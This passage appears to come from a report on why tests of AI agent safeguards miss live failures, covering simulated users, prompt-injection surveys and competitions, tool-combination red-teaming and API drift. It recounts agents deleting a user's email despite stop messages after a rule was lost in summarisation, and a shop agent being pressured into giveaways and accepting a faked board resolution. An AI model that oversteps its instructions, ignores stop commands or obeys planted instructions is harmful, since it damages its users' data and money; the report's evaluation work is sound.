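Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator to see who caused each failure. The user alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Real users more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A guard that checks the agent's actions against the shop's records may miss such failures, because a customer can ask for the wrong thing and still be entitled to it.

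### Do people refuse the wrong action?

Both studies measured whether the agent completed its task but not how often users refused a wrong proposal, so neither estimates r.

People probably have a lower r than simulated users. A simulated user processes the whole confirmation prompt, and its instructions describe what the customer wants. It starts every task afresh, so it cannot get tired of prompts. A person may be in a hurry, unsure what the prompt means, or used to clicking "approve".

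But the simulators' cooperativeness could push r the other way. In one of Zhou and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent looked up a reservation that was not the New York–Chicago trip the customer had asked about. The simulated user apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The real person doing the same task answered "No" and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. Chen Silva, the simulated customer in the tablet refund, also accepted a refund that the shop's policy did not allow. Testers could measure the difference by having an agent deliberately propose a wrong change and counting how many simulated and real users refuse it.

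People may also fail to notice a wrong result. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Some of these judgments were probably right, because τ-bench accepts only one final state and some of its tasks contain errors. But a customer who misses a wrong result afterwards would probably also have missed it in a confirmation prompt.

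Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering account, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. These rates don't show how often users refuse dangerous requests, because most of the requests were probably safe. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous and users refuse 30, the approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all five dangerous requests or none of them.

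The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. This suggests that people do read some requests before answering, though they may have disliked the approach rather than spotted a danger. Users also see a plan once, whereas permission prompts repeatedly interrupt the work.

Many users also turn prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, prompts could flag at most 75% of them, so d would be no higher than 0.75. A test that always leaves prompts on would not measure this effect.

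In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which gives a direct estimate of r. The automatic guard missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. Having these testers review everything the guard allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

That estimate may not apply to other users. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and a reviewer who rarely saw a prompt might pay more attention to each one. Anthropic published the results to support making the guard the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. A shopper who confirms a single refund won't develop a habit of approving, but can still make a mistake, as the customer in CARE did by confirming a card for the wrong order.

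### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business. Its customers are simulated by a formula that the software runs once a day. GPT-4o first supplies a reference price, normal sales level and price sensitivity for each product. The software then adjusts sales for the agent's prices, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the choice of products, and adds random variation. These customers buy less if a price is too high, but they can't ask for a discount.

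In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Parts of the first phase were simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. But the customers were Anthropic employees who paid for goods and could message the agent on Slack.

According to Anthropic, employees soon began to haggle. They talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. Claudius gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee questioned whether a staff discount made sense when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

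For the second phase, the developers used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. As a safeguard, they also added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so the shop was still giving up revenue in other ways. A test that counted only discounts would have overstated how well the safeguard worked.

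Claudius became much better at ordinary business, such as finding products and setting profitable prices, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. It still had trouble with requests nobody had planned for. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its manager agent were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another case, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager agent, and Claudius believed it. In the confusion that followed, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected the shop's chief executive.

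Employees eventually grew tired of trying to trick the agent, so Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 bought for "marketing purposes", according to the newspaper's account republished by To Vima. When one journalist cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, it cut every price to zero, according to FlowingData (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 in three weeks. Reporters also faked a board resolution, which both Claudius and its manager accepted.

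Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a business consistently over a long period, so the lack of haggling isn't a flaw in the benchmark. But an agent could do well on it without ever having to refuse a customer. Customers at the real shop applied kinds of pressure that the benchmark left out. The shop doesn't show how common that pressure would be elsewhere, because AI company employees and reporters looking for weaknesses are unusual customers. Newer models may also be harder to persuade than the 2025 models that ran the shop.

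### The case for simulated users

Simulated users are fast, cheap and repeatable. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) call live human testing the "gold standard" but consider it prohibitively expensive. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons of agents. They suggest then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, covering every domain and both easy and hard tasks, to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. A simulator can make every agent look better than it is and still rank them correctly, and tests with simulated customers have sometimes predicted how agents would rank in production.

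A simulator can also predict a simple decision without reproducing the behaviour that led to it. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a language model repeat each person's tasks using a description of that person. The simulated shoppers matched people well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were right with the share of real purchases that were predicted). But only about 2% of them chose the same product as the person they simulated. The high F1 score could also reflect how many people bought something, since a program that always predicted a purchase would score the same if 82% of them did.

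Simulated users can also differ from people in tasks without tools. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 human and 1,856 simulated conversations about gifts, travel, recipes and learning new skills. People tended to work through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An agent that previews its actions in stages might therefore get too little practice with simulated users.

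### Basing simulators on real conversations

The simplest fix is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models often exaggerate the behavior such instructions ask for. Without such instructions, the simulators they tested matched real users' style only 6–8% of the time.

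Another approach is to train a model on messages from real users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes research in which assistants performed worse with such models, and interprets the drop as evidence of weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But when Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models, including UserLM-8B, the agent did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. An agent's lower success rate can therefore result from the simulator's errors as well as from its realism.

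*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) keeps a general-purpose model but uses real conversations to choose its instructions. A program writes a range of characters for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a customer worried about privacy. A language model repeatedly revises the program so that the characters' messages are more like those of real users and cover more of their variety. For the shop and airline tasks, the real messages came from Zhou and colleagues' study. In a blind test, human judges took the new simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

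The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with these characters and another only on conversations with the standard simulator, then tested both with 36 people in 239 live chats. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% with the standard training to 10.2% with the new one, while task success rose from 29.5% to 36.4%. If each agent had about 120 chats, unwanted actions fell from roughly 22 cases to 12. That improvement is promising but could be partly due to chance, and the increase in task success is even less certain.

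A simulator that writes like a person may still not make decisions like one. The researchers measured realism with 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back, all calculated from the user's messages alone. A message such as "yes, go ahead" doesn't show whether the agent had proposed the right action. To simulate r, developers would need records of how real people answered both correct and incorrect proposals, how long each person took, and how many prompts they had already seen.

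## Which real tasks and hostile content are missing from test suites?

Even a perfectly realistic simulated customer can ask only for what the test suite contains. Live agents often face a long tail of task types that are each rare but together common.

Suppose 80% of an online shop's requests are of 20 familiar kinds, such as late parcels and simple returns. The other 20% are of 2,000 unusual kinds, such as a refund for a customer who has died, and each kind accounts for one request in 10,000. If a developer drew 300 test requests at random from the shop's records, about 60 would be unusual, so the test would cover at most about 3% of the unusual kinds. A suite the developer wrote from scratch might cover even fewer, since it could include only situations the developer had thought of.

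### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose an agent passes 300 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a safeguard passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 tests, the limit is about 1%, so a clean record is still compatible with 1,000 failures in 100,000 live actions. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

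The rule assumes the tests are independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each produces 300 results, but if a task nearly always turns out the same way, the repeats add little information. The limit is then closer to 3 ÷ 30, or 10%.

It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of live use. If all 300 tests used the shop's familiar kinds of request, they would provide no direct evidence about the rest. An agent that never failed on familiar requests but failed on 10% of the unusual ones would fail 2,000 times in 100,000, twice the supposed limit. Developers can reweight test results to match the live mix of tasks, but reweighting can't show how the agent handles kinds of task that the suite leaves out.

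### The agent that emptied a real inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, which give this account:

1. Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told to. This had worked well on a small "toy" inbox.
2. Yue gave it the same instruction for a real inbox.
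3. The real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the conversation, and the summary lost the instruction.
4. The agent began deleting mail. Yue sent three messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on.
5. Yue ran to the computer to stop it.

The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" that came from overconfidence after weeks of success with the toy inbox. The lost instruction may not be the whole explanation, because Yue had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive but may have missed one.

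Testing for more weeks with the toy inbox would not have revealed the problem if that inbox was always too small to trigger a summary. Both of Yue's safeguards, the request for confirmation and the messages to stop, also depended on the model following written instructions. Email software could instead have refused any deletion that Yue hadn't approved with a click.

### How a summary loses an instruction

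A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task nearly fills the window, the agent's software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation, and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary has to preserve the goal, the progress and the next step, so it can easily omit a rule from the start of the conversation.

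In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox case with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of them.

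The agent deleted mail in two of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived compaction, and in 28 of the 75 where it did not. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so an agent can also disobey a rule that is still in its context. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions.

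Short tests miss this failure because many never fill the context window, so the software never compacts anything, and because compaction does less damage to short conversations. When Wang and colleagues inserted such instructions into records of agents using tools, summaries kept up to about 90% of them at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens or more, the average across all methods and conversation types was 17%, though that includes two simple methods that kept none.

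A suite that tests only well-known dangers could also miss most of the rule violations that occur after compaction, when software replaces an agent's earlier conversation with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on requests that broke a rule they had received earlier. None broke the rule while it was in view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and by only 6 points for widely accepted ones, such as not deleting a production database. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones preserved more rules. In a smaller experiment, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which the software did not summarize.

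Even on long benchmarks, scores may not reflect the loss of rules during compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran more capable models on tasks long enough to need compaction. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program without going online, copying the original, or basing its version on it. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. But compacting more often barely changed the scores for the two models with large context windows that compacted often enough to compare.

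The scores held up because the agent could reread its own files to recover its progress, while the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as instructions about what to build. To detect the loss, testers can force a compaction partway through a task and then give the agent a chance to break one of the rules.

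### Attackers who adapt

In live use, attackers plant instructions in the pages, messages and files that an agent reads. Prompt injection, the kind of attack that WASP tests, works because the model receives the user's request and this content as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts it should treat as instructions.

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks that testers write or collect in advance. This allows a fair comparison between guards, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from Gray Swan AI, Meta and elsewhere, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

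A rate of 0.5% may sound safe, but participants made nearly 600 attempts each on average. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − 0.995ᵏ

That gives 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. Real attempts aren't independent, since a skilled attacker learns from failures and an unskilled one may repeat the same mistake. These figures therefore only show how quickly small chances add up.

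The competition also shows that a fixed set of attacks can mislead developers. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked against the open model Qwen, but none worked against the closed models. A closed model tested only on those 95 would get a perfect score, even though participants had beaten every closed model in the competition with other attacks.

Chen found a similar gap with attacks on the compaction step. One model resisted a fixed attack every time but failed in 65% of runs after Chen optimised the attack. Chen also tested a defence that puts the rule back after every compaction. It prevented every violation in the main experiment, including under fixed attacks, but still failed in some cases in a later stress test.

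The user's wording can also weaken an agent's resistance. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) planted test instructions in the technical information that a web server sends with each page. Three Claude models ignored them by default, but obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told the agent to follow the site's directions. The test was small and run by a company that sells agent security, but a fixed test suite with only one version of the user's request would have missed the effect.

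### How common are planted instructions?

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. Many were meant to stop AI systems from copying a site's content or to make them produce nonsense. Across this search and two additional sources, they confirmed 15,387 instructions, of which only 13 were meant to extract confidential information.

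Khodayari and colleagues sorted these instructions into 363 templates. The 54 most common covered 95% of cases, while 144 appeared only once. A fixed test set built from those 54 would look thorough but omit the other 309. Random sampling would not help much with the most harmful kinds, because a sample of 300 instructions from this collection would have about a 78% chance of including no attempt at data theft.

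Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also found mostly unsophisticated attempts, many of them pranks or experiments. But the number in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive that Google searched, which Khodayari and colleagues also used, leaves out most social media. Neither search covered private email, where an attacker can write to an agent directly.

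Outright attacks are rarer still on GitHub, the code-sharing site. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to agents. It found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. It didn't count attacks in visible text, so the total is probably higher.

An average like this can understate the risk to a particular agent. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project itself was running, and 19 targeted projects belonging to six major technology companies. A well-known project with a powerful agent should expect more attacks than average.

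Rarity also makes missed attacks hard to notice. At the average attack rate, an agent that read 100,000 GitHub items would encounter an average of 0.03 attacks, so months without an incident are little evidence that its guard works. Developers have to plant attacks to measure d, the probability that the guard flags a hazard, and use surveys of live content to estimate how often attacks occur.

An attack that gets past a guard can still fail. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none after they removed the hidden text.

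### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a guard flags 95% of pages with planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. Its developer tests it on a suite in which half the pages contain planted instructions, then uses it on the web, where 8 pages per million do.

| | Test suite | Live web |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Pages with planted instructions | 5,000 | 80 |
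| Of those, flagged | 4,750 | 76 |
| Of those, missed | 250 | 4 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 50 | about 100,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 0.08% |

The guard works equally well in both columns, but on the live web only about one alarm in 1,300 is correct. In general, if b is the share of pages with planted instructions and f is the probability that the guard flags a harmless page:

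share of alarms that are correct = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

For half of its live alarms to be correct, the guard could wrongly flag only about one in 130,000 harmless pages. A suite with 5,000 harmless pages is too small to confirm a rate that low. By the rule of three, confirming it would take about 390,000 such pages with no false alarms.

The GitHub survey is a real example. Nakibly and Babo used two language models in turn to screen the hidden text, then removed text that came from the projects' own templates. Human reviewers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the models had labelled as attacks. The other 987 amount to only 7 false alarms per million items searched, yet they made up 97% of the alarms. The models had given 11 of the 43 confirmed attacks a different label, so a system that acted only on the "attack" label would have missed them.

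Suites can also make false alarms look rarer than they are by leaving out harmless text that resembles an attack. Google reports that most matches in a simple search were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. On GitHub, 101 of the 1,019 supposed attacks were projects' instructions to their own agents. Andrews found injection attempts, mostly pranks, in the headers of 30 sites. But Andrews calculated that a detector that checked only header names would have flagged 910 sites whose headers weren't aimed at AI.

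If a person must review every alarm from a guard, frequent false alarms may also reduce r, the probability that the person responds correctly, as repeated prompts appeared to do in Anthropic's experiment. If the guard instead blocks flagged pages automatically, the agent loses access to many harmless pages.

### Searching 914 tools for harmful combinations

Harm can also come from a combination of ordinary tools that nobody thought to test together. With 914 tools, there are about 640 trillion possible sequences of five calls, far too many to try. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, narrow the search in five steps:

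1. A language model lists what each tool needs, what it changes and what harm it could cause.
2. The software links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. Creating a document, for example, makes it possible to share one. About 3.5% of all ordered pairs have such a link.
3. Starting from a tool that could cause a chosen harm, the software follows the links backwards at random to build a sequence.
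4. The model writes a harmless user request and a starting situation in which that sequence could cause the harm.
5. After running the agent, the system varies sequences that caused harm and tries to repair those that got stuck.

Jung and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios each, using tools from 30 services such as email, online payments and file storage. On average, 19.2% of the scenarios caused harm, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two earlier methods. The agents used 41.5% of the tools at least once, compared with 13.9% and 23.7% for the earlier methods. The harm rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in live use, because every scenario was designed to make harm possible.

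Testing a tool once also leaves most of its combinations with other tools untested. The 1,000 runs contained at most 998 different sequences of tools. In their survey of benchmarks, Li and colleagues similarly warn that counts of the risks covered often overstate how thoroughly the tests examine them.

X-AgentRed widens the range of tasks but still simulates everything around the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the scenarios, produces the tools' responses and tracks changes in each service. It was also one of the four models tested, and had the lowest harm rate at 7.6%. Two other language models judge each scenario, which counts as harmful only if both agree that harm occurred. Counting scenarios that either judge considered harmful would have raised the harm rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, so the results depend heavily on the judges. Jung and colleagues also ran each configuration only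 once.

X-AgentRed is therefore more useful for finding tool combinations to investigate than for measuring risk. A developer would need to rebuild the harmful scenarios with real software to see whether the services would allow the harmful actions, and check usage records to see how often agents combine the same tools.

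## How do changes in live websites and APIs make a test result out of date?

A test suite that covers the right tasks and attacks can still be out of date because the live services have changed, often without causing an error message. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) repeated 246 recorded agent runs on live tool servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% had the same result as before. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned something different, and only 0.4% showed clear breakage, such as a changed format. Another 320 calls failed for unidentified reasons.

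Many of these differences would not affect a safeguard. Results from developer tools matched 90% of the time, while searches of scholarly and government sources, where new material appears constantly, matched 19–25% of the time. But a developer who relied on error messages to detect changes would have missed most of them, including any that did affect a safeguard.

### Page layout and wording

Suppose a guard requires user confirmation whenever a browser agent clicks a button labelled "Delete". If the website renames the button "Remove", the agent carries on deleting, but the guard is no longer triggered. The only sign is a drop in confirmation requests, which a developer could mistake for safer behaviour.

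Two users may see different versions of the same page even on the same day. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists translated pages, pop-ups and A/B tests (in which a site shows different versions to different visitors) among the ordinary variations that can break an agent's rules for finding buttons.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests web agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, while keeping the tasks and data the same. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to design changes, while agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single design. The experiments used open models and measured task success, so they don't show how often a redesign causes a safeguard to fail.

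### API fields and permissions

A guard that checks only a tool's name might allow every call to "archive order". If the tool's developer adds an option that permanently deletes the order, the guard will allow deletions too.

A tool's default settings can also change. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, sent the same request to two versions of GitHub's tool server. The request named a new code repository but left out the privacy setting. Version 1.4 defaulted to a private repository and version 1.3 to a public one. If a developer tests a guard with version 1.4 and a later rollback restores 1.3, the guard may approve a request that publishes private code.

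In that case, the tool's description changed along with its behaviour. In another, version 0.22.2 of a database tool changed data in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 blocked such changes. Both versions had the same description, so comparing descriptions would not reveal the difference.

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry. Of these, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, though most of these changes were rewritten descriptions and many may be harmless. More seriously, 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions,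 so it cannot show whether a tool has gained a destructive option.

Updates can also make agents worse at completing tasks. Liu and colleagues had a language model modify 123 servers over five rounds, and GPT-5.4's task completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them had little effect. The researchers also tested 50 real older versions, where GPT-5.4 scored lower (6.63) than on the current ones (7.56). They describe these results as confirmation, but the results show that scores depend on the version, not that real updates usually lower them.

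### The agent's own model and prompts

An agent can change while the services it uses stay the same. Suppose a guard checks every call to a shop's delete tool, and the developer switches to a more capable model. The new model writes a script that deletes records through the shop's API, so the guard never checks the deletion. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also called an API directly.

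Small changes to instructions can also affect results. In LIMBO, removing one instruction led to more duplicates. A developer therefore needs to record the model and prompts with the guard's score, and repeat the test when either changes.

A company that rents access to a model may not know when the provider changes it. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of responses to check whether an API still serves the same model. This method can detect a new model, but the developer still has to find out whether the safeguard works with that model.

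### What people ask the agent to do

Suppose a guard catches 95% of wrongful refunds and 60% of wrongful subscription cancellations. Refunds make up 90% of the hazardous actions in the test:

share caught in the test = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%

The shop then starts selling more subscriptions, and the hazardous actions become half refunds and half cancellations:

share caught in live use = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%

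The guard's miss rate is now more than double its rate in the test, although nobody has changed the guard, the agent or the tools. These numbers are illustrative, but agent performance varies widely by type of task. In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday errands, Claude Opus 5 scored 51.1 out of 100 on shopping and 25.4 on rental housing.

### What live-web benchmarks have recorded

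Developers of benchmarks that use live websites have to replace tasks that stop working, so they keep some of the best records of drift. Many of the tasks come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection covering 137 websites. *WebCanvas* (2024) and *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) each checked a sample of them. Xue and colleagues then built *Online-Mind2Web*, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and keep a log of the tasks they replace. *RMSWeb* (2026) reports a similar check of WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites.

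| Benchmark | Who checked it, and when | Tasks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | *WebCanvas*, 2024 | 780 | 96 (12%) had expired |
| Mind2Web | Xue and colleagues, 2025 | 650 | 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded steps |
| Online-Mind2Web | Its maintainers, November 2025 to 2 January 2026 | 300 | They replaced 46 (15%) |
| WebVoyager | *RMSWeb*, 2026 | 643 | 55 (9%) were outdated beyond repair |

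These figures don't give a single rate of decay, because each team counted different things. The 47% includes tasks that may still be possible by a different route. Some tasks that Online-Mind2Web replaced were on sites with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors.

*Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one agent completed 60.3% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks but 69.2% of the 536 that remained after the researchers removed outdated, impossible and blocked ones. Two teams could therefore publish scores about nine points apart for the same agent on the same benchmark if only one of them removed those tasks.

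Early scores on these benchmarks are also out of date as measures of what agents can do. The best agent that Xue and colleagues tested in 2025, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for a model released in 2026. The 46 replaced tasks could account for at most 15 points of that increase, which is less than half.

The software around the model also affects the score. On Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 42.33% with one agent program and 32.00% with another. The first is still the highest score there, but only because the leaderboard has stopped adding new models.

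In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) score an agent's claims against the current version of the web pages it cites. They saved one set of answers to 77 tasks and scored it three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because prices, availability and other details had changed. When they ran three agents again after 30 days, the new answers showed no general decline, and the agents ranked in the same order. Re-scoring old answers can therefore show that the web has changed, but testers have to run the agent again to find out whether the agent has adapted.

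### Frozen copies and live sites

ToolBench, an early benchmark that used thousands of real APIs, had a similar problem with tools that stopped working. *StableToolBench* (2024) replaced direct access with a server that returns a saved response if it has one. If not, the server tries the real API, and if that is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 APIs. It also reports that many failing tools had lowered the scores in ToolBench's data, so the APIs caused some of the failures that had appeared to be the models'.

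Tools can stop working even when they share a common standard such as MCP, which *LiveMCPBench* (2025) presents as a more stable basis for such tests. When Liu and colleagues checked remote MCP servers every week, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

A frozen copy of a site lets testers repeat a test exactly, but it becomes less like the real site over time. A live site stays current, but two runs a month apart may not be comparable. *WebForge* (2026) adds a third goal, testing at scale, and argues that no existing benchmark achieves high realism, repeatability and scale together.

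Testing safeguards on recordings can also give misleading results. Kamiński and colleagues score models on recorded responses so that every model faces the same conditions. But a recording only contains responses to calls like those the original agent made, so an agent that takes a new route gets an error and usually fails the task. A safeguard that blocks an action may force the agent to take a new route, and the test could then count a successful block and a sensible alternative as a failure.

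The benchmark *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) uses live pages but limits its questions to facts that should stay the same when a page's layout changes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), another benchmark, checks the information an agent finds and lets the agent choose its sources. Both suit research tasks, but neither tests whether a safeguard still stops a deletion.

### How quickly a result expires

Suppose an agent depends on n interfaces, and each has a probability q per week of a change that matters to the safeguard. If changes are independent, then after w weeks:

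chance that nothing important has changed = (1 − q)^(n × w)

If 10 interfaces each have a 1% chance of changing in any given week, the chance that none has changed is about 90% after one week, below half after seven weeks and about 7% (0.99^260) after 26 weeks. These estimates assume that the interfaces change independently, so they would be too low if a single update changed several at once.

The 1% is illustrative, but data on real tools suggest it's a reasonable order of magnitude. Chen and colleagues checked 59 tools on 16 MCP servers for eleven weeks, keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven tools changed their responses, or about 1.1% of the tools per week. Some of those changes might not matter to a safeguard, so the rate of important changes could be lower.

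### Keeping results current

Contract tests regularly call the real API to check that it still behaves as the agent's software expects. To catch GitHub's changed default, a test would have to create a repository in a spare account and check whether it is public. Chen and colleagues compare a tool's responses with a trusted record, but their method missed two altered tools because none of the saved test calls triggered the difference. The method also cannot detect side effects that don't appear in a response.

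Pinning the version of every tool reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, as the seven altered tools show. A pinned version may also stop working when other software changes. Agents can avoid some problems by specifying important settings themselves. When Kim and Kang explicitly requested a private repository, both versions treated the request as private.

Scheduled re-testing finds problems that automatic checks miss. Running an unchanged agent alongside the new one would help testers tell whether a different result came from a change in the site or in the agent. For the same reason, *RMSWeb* tested all its models within the same period. But re-testing on live services can cause real harm, and a service can change the day after a test. Continuing to measure after release can help detect such changes.

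Developers can also put an expiry date on each result. At the rates above, a result would have to expire after about a week to keep at least a 90% chance that the interfaces it describes are still the same. A fixed date doesn't account for sudden changes, so a result should expire early if the developer changes the model, prompts or tools.

*ETDI* (2025) points out that a provider can change a tool after the user has approved it without triggering another approval prompt. It proposes versioned tool definitions that require fresh approval after a change. But among the registry servers that changed, Kraishan found a median of only one day between changed versions, and frequent prompts could teach people to approve changes without reading them. A guard could instead block every tool or button it doesn't recognise, but it would also stop harmless work after each redesign.

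Benchmarks can also include scripted changes. Meta's *Gaia2* (2026) tests agents in a simulated environment that changes while they work, and checks the agent actions that alter it. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying software, contrasts this with Vending-Bench, where time advances only when the agent acts.

*VibeLifeBench* covers longer periods, with a median of 29 simulated days per task. Its 200 tasks use 22 mock services and 7,453 scripted events. The agent gets no notice of 1,483 of those events, such as a flight delay that appears only if it checks the booking again. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score of seven models, at 32.5 out of 100. It also had the highest pass rate on checks of whether it stayed within its authority, but that rate was only 34.8%. A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the agent overstepped, because many important checks require a written record.

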